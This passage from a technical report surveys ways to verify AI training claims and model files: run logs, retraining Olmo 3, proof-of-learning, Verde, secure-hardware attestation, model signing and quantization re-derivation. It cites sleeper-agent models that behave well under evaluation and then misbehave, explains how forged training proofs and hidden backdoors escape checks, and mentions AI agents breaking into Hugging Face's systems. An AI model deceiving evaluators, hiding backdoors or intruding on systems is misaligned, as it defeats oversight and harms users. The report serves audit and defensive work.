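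The team then moved the weights into a slightly different architecture with an extra normalisation step in attention. The spikes disappeared, and according to the Google Open Source Blog, the model recovered within about 10 billion tokens. Replaying the training would therefore require both versions of the architecture code, because the version published with the final model would not run the early steps correctly.

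Marin's software automatically skipped steps that looked abnormal compared with the previous 128. If a checkpoint does not include the measurements from the preceding 128 steps, a replay that starts from it may skip different steps than the original run did.

### Choosing and averaging checkpoints

Developers often release a checkpoint other than the last one. OLMo 2 1B Instruct comes from step 2,000 of its final reinforcement learning stage, and Banaei and colleagues continued their own runs beyond that point. The 120-billion-weight model in *Reversible Foundations* (2026) comes from step 5,161 of a run that continued to step 5,184.

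That model's pretraining reached step 3,009, but the checkpoint from that step was unreadable, so the next stage started from step 2,909. The last 100 pretraining steps appear in the log but had no effect on the released weights.

Developers may also average the weights of several runs. Banaei and colleagues note that the Allen Institute released three versions of a late training stage for OLMo 2 1B, which differed in their random seeds. With three such sets of weights, a simple average is

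w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

Averaging the three files is one of the easiest steps to verify, because anyone who has them can repeat it in seconds or minutes. The record needs to include each file's hash and share in the average, the number format and the order of addition.

A model can have several parents even if their weights were never averaged. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the model's developers trained expert models in separate domains, then combined them through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. To repeat that step, a developer would need every expert, even though none of their weights appear directly in the final file.

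### Reconstructing the branches

Suppose the hospital's supplier fine-tunes its model over two weeks, as in this invented timeline.

| Date | What the supplier does | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Trains on example summaries | Open model | A |
| 4 March | Runs 400 steps of reinforcement learning | A | B |
| 6 March | Halves the learning rate after the reward collapses, and restarts | B at step 250 | C |
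| 8 March | Tries a different grader | A | D |
| 11 March | Averages two models | C and D | E |
| 12 March | Releases the model | E | Version 1.0 |

Version 1.0 descends from A through two branches. Its history includes the first 250 steps of B but not the last 150. If someone later finds a fault in the grader used for D, a record of only A, B and C would not show that the released model is affected.

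A training run can include extensive branches that developers later discard. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, for the largest model in its open family, 69% of the loss spikes in the first phase of pretraining and 35% in the second occurred on such branches. For an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025) reconstructs a "clean" run by joining the chain of checkpoints that led to the final weights.

That chain is enough to replay the training. An investigator who wants to know why the developers chose it also needs the abandoned branches, since they may show that a safer checkpoint existed or that a problem had appeared before. To support both uses, a run log should contain:

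- an identifier for each branch, with the hash of its starting checkpoint and the first and last steps that count towards the release;
- the code, settings, software and hardware for each branch;
- the position in the data at every restart, and any batches skipped or repeated;
- each manual change, with the step, the time, the person responsible and the reason;
- for reinforcement learning, the tokens, their probabilities and grades, the grader's version and the weights that generated each attempt;
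- for a merged model, the hashes of all its parents and the exact calculation;
- for a release, the checkpoints considered and the test results behind the choice.

The weights that generated each attempt need their own entry. Many systems generate text while training continues, so those weights may be several updates old by the time the training program uses the attempt.

A complete log is not enough if the files it refers to are gone. During its earlier 8B run, Marin saved temporary checkpoints frequently and deleted them as new ones arrived. This is a sensible way to save storage, but a developer should keep any checkpoint from which a branch starts. Otherwise an auditor may have to retrain from a much earlier point to reach where the branch starts.

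## Checking a training claim without an exact rerun

Few developers train with arithmetic that others can repeat bit for bit, and some fine-tuning runs depend on tools that no longer exist. An auditor can still test a training claim, though less conclusively, by training a new model from the published recipe and comparing how the two models behave, checking samples of the original training record, or relying on a signed statement from secure hardware of what it ran.

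### Retraining Olmo 3 on different chips

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes a very large behavioural reproduction, in which a Google team retrained the seven-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute had trained the original on GPUs with PyTorch, while Google used its own AI chips (TPUs) and training software (MaxText). The Allen Institute had released the data, code, settings, checkpoints and logs, so the engineers had nearly everything they needed.

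They began with the original's initial weights, saved before the first training step. To check that they had converted the file correctly, they ran the same text through the model in both programs. On long texts, the two versions agreed on the most probable next token 98.75% of the time, so software alone caused some disagreement before any training.

The team then trained on about 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps. The loss followed the Allen Institute's published curve and met it at the end. The engineers also tested both models on text outside the training data and found a fault in the data loader that had made the copy look better than the original. The copy had memorised text, which lowers the loss on that text but doesn't help with new text. An auditor who compared only the training losses could have mistaken the fault for an improvement.

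The run also survived several interruptions. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* explains that the seed fixes the order of the data, as in Open-1B's loader, so a restarted run needs only the step number to resume at the right place in the data. When a machine failed during a second, shorter training stage, the program repeated 127 steps, and the logged loss differed by 0.000 from the first attempt. About 1.05 million steps into the main run, the team lost three quarters of its chips and continued on the rest with the same total batch size. Amirkhanyan and colleagues compared only logged losses here, not hashes of the weights.

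The match is good evidence that the public recipe is complete. If the Allen Institute had relied on a large undisclosed dataset, the copy would probably have done worse. The Allen Institute's team co-wrote the post, so the audit was not fully independent, but anyone with enough chips could repeat it.

The match is much weaker evidence about the details of the recipe, because it held even where the two runs differed. The original run used two joined learning-rate schedules, while Google used a single one. In a side experiment, the engineers halved the number of attention heads (the parallel units that relate pieces of text) and doubled their size, and the loss still matched the original's for the first 120 billion tokens. A shorter run from new random weights also followed the original's curve closely for about 50,000 steps. An auditor with only the loss curves could not have told which schedule,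 architecture or starting weights the developer had used.

### How close a match should be

To judge a gap between two models, an auditor needs to know how much honestly reported runs normally differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size used the same data and settings but different seeds, which determined the starting weights and the grouping of text into batches.

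Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by luck:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two honest runs can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions, far more than the 5–7% that Ma and colleagues found between fine-tuning runs, which all started from the same pretrained model.

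An auditor therefore has to compare average scores and allow for their normal spread. One option is to train several small versions of the model with different seeds and treat a gap of more than two standard deviations as suspicious. Using this threshold, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the fifty runs, both at the largest size and both with loss spikes. An honest developer with an unlucky seed could fail such a test, and nobody knows how well a spread measured on models with 410 million weights applies to a model with seven billion or more.

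### Hidden behaviour and matching scores

Matching results on every test would not rule out a backdoor. Suppose a trigger phrase appears by chance in one of every billion ordinary prompts. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 0.001% chance of including it.

A developer may also train a model specifically to pass the usual tests. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved well during evaluation and switched to unwanted behaviour later. Such a model and an honestly trained copy would both appear well behaved on those tests.

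The auditor does gain a second model with a known history. A user who distrusts the original weights can run the second model instead. It would not contain a backdoor that the first developer had secretly added, but it would still have learned from any poisoned text in the public data.

### Proof-of-learning

Retraining a model takes about as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to check only parts of the training record. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed one such method for settling disputes over stolen models and checking work done by hired computers.

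The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, along with the settings, the list of examples used between checkpoints and a signature for those examples. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first of each pair and trains on the listed examples. The result should land close to the second. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition as

distance between w(i+1) and g(w(i), x(i)) ≤ ε

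Here w(i) is a checkpoint, x(i) is the set of training examples that follow it, g is the training procedure and ε is a tolerance for rounding. A thief who has only the final weights lacks these checkpoints, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking a convincing series of them would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

Researchers later found ways to fake a proof with less work, mostly by exploiting the verifier's error tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) restates the condition that a fake must take more work than a genuine proof, and subsequent attacks broke that condition. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of the known tricks. An attacker can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the stolen ones, or add small distortions to the training examples so that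 each update moves the weights closer to the stolen ones.

Checking only a sample of updates creates another weakness. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) shows that an attacker can influence which updates the verifier checks, because the original scheme favoured those with the largest weight changes. According to the paper, proving the scheme secure would require solving open problems in learning theory.

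Forgery is the more serious problem for an auditor of training data. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, a dishonest trainer can replace examples in the record with others that produce almost the same updates. If the hospital's supplier had trained on a letter without permission, it might be able to list a different letter in the record and still pass the check.

### Proof-of-training-data

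Choi and colleagues address a harder problem than Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning, which has to stop only cheats who want to spend less than the original training cost. A developer who trained in full on forbidden data and wants to hide it may be willing to spend more.

Their main test relies on short-term memorisation. Right after a language model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage is unusually low compared with its loss on held-out text. The memorisation score is

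m(d, w) = average held-out loss − loss on passage d

If the held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 3.0, the score is 0.2. If the developer actually trained on a passage between two checkpoints, its score should jump at the second checkpoint and then fade. A verifier can look for this pattern in every part of the run by testing just 1% of the passages, without retraining.

A second rule removes the freedom to choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. The developer has to compute the seed from the data:

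seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a number the developer picks. Changing a single character in one example gives a new seed, and so an unrelated order and unrelated starting weights. A developer who alters the data list afterwards will find that the checkpoints no longer fit the order.

The researchers tried these checks on a model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The checks exposed a record that combined two runs, another with invented checkpoints in the middle, and runs that had skipped part of the declared data. They used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, plus whatever was needed to retrain suspicious segments. The memorisation pattern was clearer in a model with a billion weights, though it weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

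Undisclosed data is much harder to find than missing data, because the verifier cannot test the model on passages nobody has listed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far and retraining confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, as would a backdoor or a small direct edit to the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that they tested attacks only one at a time.

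The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, since the developer cannot hash data that the model has not yet generated. It could therefore verify the pretraining of the hospital's model but not the later stages in which the supplier graded the model's own answers. And the verifier has to see the training data, code and checkpoints, which many developers would refuse to share.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

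These schemes allow a tolerance because different chips round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* removes the need for one by having the trainer record the rounding.

The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and then rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between chips normally affect only the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding usually erases them. Rounding fails to erase them when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if the results were rounded to whole numbers, one chip might get 2.5001 and round up to 3, while another gets 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore logs "up" or "down" for values near such a boundary, and an auditor using another chip follows the log to round them the same way.

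An auditor who repeats the whole run can compare hashes with the trainer. If the final hashes differ, the two can search backwards for the first step at which they disagree. The scheme works as long as at least one auditor is honest. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the main obstacle. For a language model with 117 million weights, the log took about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the text, a run of 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes, even for a model that small. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, so almost all of that storage would be wasted, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which decisions it will need.

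A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding decisions to favour one outcome. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, since so few decisions affect the result and the trainer still has to use the agreed data. Gensyn's more basic objection is that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay within the extra digits.

### Verde's search for the first disputed step

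Gensyn's Verde (2025) lets a client with little computing power settle a disagreement between companies that ran the same training job. It requires arithmetic that gives the same bits on every machine, so that two honest companies always produce the same hash. The RepOps library, later used for Open-1B, provides this arithmetic.

Suppose the hospital pays companies A and B to fine-tune its model for 8,000 steps on the same letters, and they return different weights. The hospital asks each company for hashes of its checkpoints and compares them over several rounds to narrow down where the runs diverged. After each round, the companies repeat only the disputed steps and save checkpoints more often.

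| Round | Spacing of checkpoints | Last matching hash | First different hash | Steps each company repeats for this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | Step 2,400 | Step 2,800 | None |
| 2 | 20 steps | Step 2,640 | Step 2,660 | 400 |
| 3 | 1 step | Step 2,651 | Step 2,652 | 20 |

The companies agree on the state after step 2,651 but not after step 2,652. They repeat step 2,652 once more and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it, such as each matrix product. In total, each company has repeated 421 steps, about 5% of the job. The hospital then finds the first operation whose records differ and examines the difference.

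- If A and B performed different operations, the hospital checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
- If they used different inputs, the hospital traces the input to its origin. It may come from the checkpoint both companies accepted, from the agreed letters or from an earlier operation on which their hashes match. If B had slipped in an extra letter at this step, it would show up here.
- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, the hospital does the calculation itself. For inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, the operation might be 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. If B reported 27, B is wrong.

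Operations in real models are far larger, but Gensyn estimates that even the largest one in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, so the hospital could settle the dispute on an ordinary computer.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If companies A and B make the same secret change, their hashes match and no dispute arises. Gensyn warns that companies might collude, or share a fault because they rent the same data centre.

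The client also pays for at least two training runs, and RepOps makes each one slower. On one type of GPU, training a model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps, and on an older type it took 374% longer. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights took 126% longer. Each test used a single GPU, and Gensyn extended RepOps to a cluster only later.

A mathematical proof of correct training would make the second company unnecessary. Gensyn estimated in 2025 that producing one takes at least 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself.

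### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can produce evidence during training, so nobody has to repeat the run. This approach usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor. An Anthropic paper on running models confidentially lists a TEE's main properties: even the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can sign an attestation that it is running the expected code.

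AICert, which Aguirre and Millet describe, is a 2024 proof of concept from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the company Mithril Security. It uses a simpler device, the trusted platform module (TPM), which most servers already contain. A TPM has registers that software can extend but not overwrite. When the machine starts, it hashes its firmware and system files one after another and adds each hash to a register:

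new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next file)

A change to any file alters the final value. AICert then adds the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM signs the result.

For the hospital, such a certificate would link the weights to a particular set of letters and training program. If a reviewer confirms that this program reads no other data, the certificate is evidence that the supplier did not also train on 10,000 unlisted letters. A manifest alone could not provide that evidence. The certificate contains only hashes, so the supplier can keep the letters private.

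Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that AICert does not detect poisoned data, and a certificate for a poisoned dataset would still be valid. They therefore go too far when they write in the same article that a verifier could also confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. When they published the article, AICert worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

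Intel researchers have extended the idea from one job to a model's whole history. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) attaches a signed record to every stage, including data preparation, training and evaluation, and links the records. A verifier can then detect an altered file, an unauthorised operator, or a skipped or out-of-order stage. *PAL\*M* (2026) covers machines that combine a processor with a GPU. It fingerprints datasets with a hash that does not depend on the order of the entries, so the fingerprint still matches if the data is shuffled before training.

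### The largest attested training job

Nobody appears to have published an attested pretraining run for a large language model. Atlas's two case studies fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, and bge-reranker, which sorts search results. The usual versions of both have well under a billion weights. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite a system that fine-tunes language models inside Intel TEEs, slowing models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. The smallest Llama 2 has seven billion weights, so this is probably the largest of these jobs, but the system was meant to protect the model and data in use, not to produce a lasting record of the training.

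Training large models inside a TEE remains difficult because they need many GPUs working together, and most widely available TEEs protect only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside a TEE as often impractical for this reason. Its method runs the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU, keeps the weights and random numbers inside the TEE, and has the TEE recompute a random sample of the GPU's results.

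*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) postpones the check until after training. The provider runs the job on ordinary chips, stores the intermediate states and gives the client hashes of them. The client can later choose any blocks for a TEE to recompute, without seeing the provider's weights. Both designs make larger jobs feasible, but a client who checks only a sample can miss a single false block, as an auditor of Open-1B can miss a single false step.

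### What the hospital would still have to trust

A signed certificate is only as reliable as the chip that signed it. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that the organisations involved manage their keys well. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. *PAL\*M* cites one such physical attack, TEE.fail, which breaks TEEs by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. The developer under audit often owns the machines or rents them from a close partner, so it may have the physical access this attack requires. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

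The hospital would also have to trust whoever reviewed the training program, because the hash only identifies the code, and a faulty or malicious program has a valid hash too. Compared with an ordinary SLSA attestation, secure hardware shifts much of the trust from the build platform's administrators to the chip's manufacturer.

| | Behavioural reproduction | Checking parts of the record | Attestation by secure hardware |
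|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A full training run | About 1.3% of the original computing for proof-of-training-data, plus some retraining; at least two full runs for Verde | Little for the checker; special hardware and some loss of speed for the developer |
| Secrecy of data | The checker needs all the data | The checker usually needs the data and often the checkpoints | The data can stay private, because the checker needs only hashes |
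| Scale shown | 7 billion weights and 5.93 trillion tokens | Memorisation pattern up to 1 billion weights; recorded rounding up to 117 million; RepOps, which Verde needs, up to 8 billion for fine-tuning on one GPU | Fine-tuning, mostly of small models; no known pretraining run of a large language model |
| What escapes | Backdoors and differences in the recipe that barely affect scores | Small additions of data or edits to the weights; with Verde, companies that make the same secret change | Poisoned data, harmful code that nobody noticed, and physical attacks on the chip |

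## Signing released weights and checking quantized copies

The hospital can check that its supplier's files have not changed by hashing the finished weights like any other files, without training data, special chips or a second training run. But a model usually comes as many files, and people often run a smaller copy that the developer never signed.

### One signature for many files

The hospital's model might come as four weights files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. If the supplier signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from version 1.1 with the chat template from version 1.0, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest for the whole set. This keeps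 the files together, and users fetch and check only one signature.

In June 2025, OpenSSF launched the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, a standard format for signing models. A manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the list. The signature goes in a separate file beside the model, so it works with any model format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this file's layers. An in-toto statement holds the hashes, an envelope joins the statement to its signature, and an outer bundle adds what a user needs to check the signature.

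Hashing each file separately also saves time, because a computer can hash several files at once and a user who downloads only one format can check just that format's files. As with a dataset manifest, a root hash can identify the whole model in other records, such as a SLSA attestation.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. They also note that someone could alter the weights after the check but before the GPU loads them. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that changing one part does not require rehashing everything. Full protection against tampering during the check would need hardware features that Intel had yet to deliver. As a simpler precaution, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends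 checking the files on download and again just before loading them.

### Signing with a short-lived certificate

OMS works with company certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys, but an attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing without long-lived keys.

1. The training job, or the engineer who runs it, proves its identity with an existing login.
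2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing program hashes the files and signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no deletions.
5. A user who downloads the model enters the identity they expect. The program checks the signature and compares the hash of every file with the manifest.

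Users can still check a signature after the certificate expires, because the publisher supplies proof that the log contains the signature. A company can also watch the log for models signed in its name, which makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model unnoticed.

Checking a signature on released weights works only if the user knows which signer to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite language models to check that granite.preview@ibm.com signed the files. A valid signature from an unknown address would mean little, since anyone can sign a file.

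### Who signs their models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and it signs each version separately. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face, though IBM's instructions still call the feature experimental. In 2025 HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported that Google was building a signing prototype for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets.

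Sigstore designed its signing software so that sites like Hugging Face could check signatures when someone uploads a model. OpenSSF describes a fuller design, in which the site signs each model under the uploader's account and shows users a "signed" status. Hugging Face does not appear to have adopted either idea, so users who download Granite from it have to run the check themselves. There is little public evidence that other leading developers of open models routinely sign their weights.

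The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity in signing. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Level | What the publisher signs | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files as one package | That it has the files the supplier released |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also links to the models and other artifacts it started from | Which exact open model the supplier declares as its starting point |
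| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Also detailed, machine-readable claims about training, tests and compliance | Whether those claims meet the hospital's own rules, without a person reading them |

OMS signatures mainly provide the first level. In September 2025, signed provenance was still planned for later releases of the OMS software. A chain can also mix levels. If the supplier reaches Level 3 but the open model's developer signs only the finished files, the hospital gets a detailed record of the fine-tuning and almost nothing about the pretraining.

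### Names and exact versions

A model's name or an alias such as "latest" can point to new weights at any time. A commit ID on Hugging Face always identifies the same weights, because the site stores models as Git repositories in which a small pointer file contains the hash of each large weights file.

Companies that run models for others often offer dated snapshots, such as "model-2026-03-31". A dated snapshot should refer to one fixed set of weights, but customers who cannot download the files have to trust the company not to change them.

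Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same name and upload different weights under the old address. Software that requested the model by name alone would then load the new weights. The researchers, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found reusable names in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues and in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose original publisher was gone and blocking their deployment.

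OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that experts advise pinning models to specific commits and keeping copies in trusted storage. If the original repository disappears, a request for a pinned commit should fail, which is inconvenient but safer than loading a stranger's weights. The hospital can keep its service running from the stored copy.

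After AI agents broke into part of its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted apps), and verified that its container images and published packages were clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a later report, summarised by the security company Elastic, Hugging Face added that the only customer content the intruders accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets. Users could confirm that a signed model's files were intact without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

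### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the publisher trained the model or whether it is safe. A broken file can also have a valid signature. Liu and Tsai cite a test of 327 quantized files that found previously unnoticed defects in some official copies.

An insider could replace the weights between the end of training and the signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible and to sign again when they publish. If the two signed manifests list different hashes for the same weights file, someone changed the file between signings.

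A publisher can also sign claims about the same files, such as the model's score on a test or the data it trained on. The signature ties each claim to the publisher, which has a reason to be honest because it could lose its customers' trust over a false claim. The hospital still has to decide whether to believe the claims.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending such claims across a model's whole life. Sharif submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is a draft, not an IETF standard. The first version dates from March 2026 and a revision from August.

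The March draft defines a chain of signed records for the training data, the finished weights, any quantized copy, the running service and each answer the service gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so the hospital could start from a summary of a clinic letter and follow the chain back to the record of the training data. The chain would expose a swapped record, but it would not show whether the signed claims are true, such as the claim in Sharif's example that all the training documents have licences.

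The record for a quantized copy contains the hashes of the original weights, the copy and the program that made it, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting copies whose errors are unusually large. But nobody can rebuild the quantizing program on another machine from its hash alone, so the record may not be enough to repeat the quantization.

### How quantization works

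Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 35 gigabytes at four bits, plus some extra data. The hospital might run a quantized copy of its model on one of its own computers.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The quantizing program therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores a short whole-number code for each weight, with a shared scale for the block. In simplified form,

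restored weight = scale × code

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.58 and 0.07. With a scale of 0.1, the program stores the codes 3, −1, 6 and 1, and the model uses 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. With a scale of 0.095, the codes stay the same but the model uses 0.285, −0.095, 0.57 and 0.095.

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Here the squared errors total about 0.0018 for the first scale and 0.0020 for the second, so it would choose the first. When two scales are almost tied, a rounding difference in the last bit can change which one the program chooses, and that choice affects every weight in the block.

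Someone other than the model's developer usually makes the quantized copy. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights. Quantizing the original again and comparing the two copies' hashes, which Liu and Tsai call re-derivation, checks this directly.

They write the process as a function of everything that can affect the result, which in this notation is

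copy = T(W, R, C, M, E)

| Symbol | Input | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| W | Original weights | The full-precision numbers to compress |
| R | Recipe | The number format for each tensor (a named array of weights, such as one matrix in a layer) |
| C | Calibration file | Estimates of which weights matter most, from running the model on sample text |
| M | Other contents | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive data |
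| E | Environment | The release of the quantizing program, the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings |

Quantizing a model takes far less computing than training it and requires few inputs, so it should be one of the easiest steps in the model's history to repeat.

### The 200 most-downloaded repositories

In a study published in October 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers with the open-source program llama.cpp. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights. The other 198 came from 61 publishers.

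The researchers chose one file from each repository, usually a common four-bit version. They read the description at the start of the file, searched the repository for the original weights and calibration file, and examined the model card, the publisher's page describing the model. A repository passed if an outsider could find all the inputs, including the environment.

None of the 198 passed. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the quantizing program's build environment. Publishers could describe it on the model card instead, but only 19 cards gave the llama.cpp release, and none named the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting.

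The original weights and any calibration file were much easier to find, and were public for 148 of the 198 repositories. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers also accepted weights from the publisher's declared base model. If the publisher had quantized a fine-tuned version, those weights would be the wrong starting point. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain full-precision weights.

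The score of zero therefore measures record-keeping, not whether anyone could reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 files by guessing the environment and checking that the hashes matched. The number that can be reproduced this way is probably higher, since they tried only a few repositories.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai ran a closer test on four repositories from one publisher, each with a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The publisher had posted the full-precision weights and calibration files and named the llama.cpp release it used. They tried to recreate the four-bit and eight-bit copies of each model, eight files in all. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. The Arm results are from an Apple computer, and x86 is the usual processor type in PCs.

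| Model and format | Tensors | x86, model card only | x86, with exact recipe | Arm, with recipe and compiler setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, four-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, four-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, four-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, eight-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, eight-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
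| Qwen3.5 4B, eight-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, eight-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With only the information on the model cards, one of the eight files matched. The cards left out the exact recipe and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Once the researchers supplied both, seven files matched on x86 and five on Arm. On x86, the recipe accounted for all of the improvement because the standard build already used the right compiler setting.

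The recipe was missing because a label such as "Q4_K_M" (the common four-bit format) does not fully describe a file. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at five, six or eight bits. A checker can read these formats from the finished file, but llama.cpp's standard setting for that label does not reproduce them. For the smallest model, the researchers tried to reproduce all 23 versions the publisher offered. With the recipe, all 23 matched on x86, whereas none had matched from the label alone.

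None of the six builds the researchers tried reproduced the published four-bit copy of the 7B model. The publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that adapts the quantizing program to the processor of the machine that builds it. On Arm, two eight-bit files differed in a single tensor, where all-zero blocks had different codes. The difference has no effect because the restored weights were the same, but a hash comparison would still reject those files.

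These results come from a favourable case, since the publisher discloses more than most. A Granite model gave similar results, but the same publisher had quantized it. The seven matches show what is possible with good records, but they cannot be used to estimate results for the other repositories.

### Calibration files and original checkpoints

The researchers also tried to recreate a calibration file from the sample text that its publisher linked. None of the new file's 186 sets of importance values exactly matched the original. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized copy. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file and record its hash, not just name the text.

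Liu and Tsai had better results with an earlier step, the conversion of the developer's checkpoint to a full-precision GGUF file, which publishers usually do before quantizing a model. When they repeated this conversion for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the result matched the published file bit for bit, so a checker could connect that file to the developer's released weights. They tested the conversion on only one repository.

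### The compiler setting and its cost

The quantizing program can be compiled with or without fused multiply-adds, which change the rounding. The Arm compiler in the study used them by default, while the standard x86 build did not. These rounding differences could lead the program to choose a different scale.

To isolate the effect, Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-weight model to four formats on both machines. Each machine produced identical files in ten repeated runs, but the two machines' files differed in three of the four formats. When they turned off fusing with the compiler option -ffp-contract=off, the files matched in all four formats.

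Turning it off barely affected the model's quality. Perplexity on a standard text rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured this for only one model and one format. They did not report whether the program ran more slowly, but a publisher needs to quantize a model only once, so some slowdown would matter little.

In July 2026, a developer proposed making this setting the default in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September. Even with the new default, a publisher would have to record the llama.cpp release, because other parts of the program can change.

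### What exact re-derivation cannot detect

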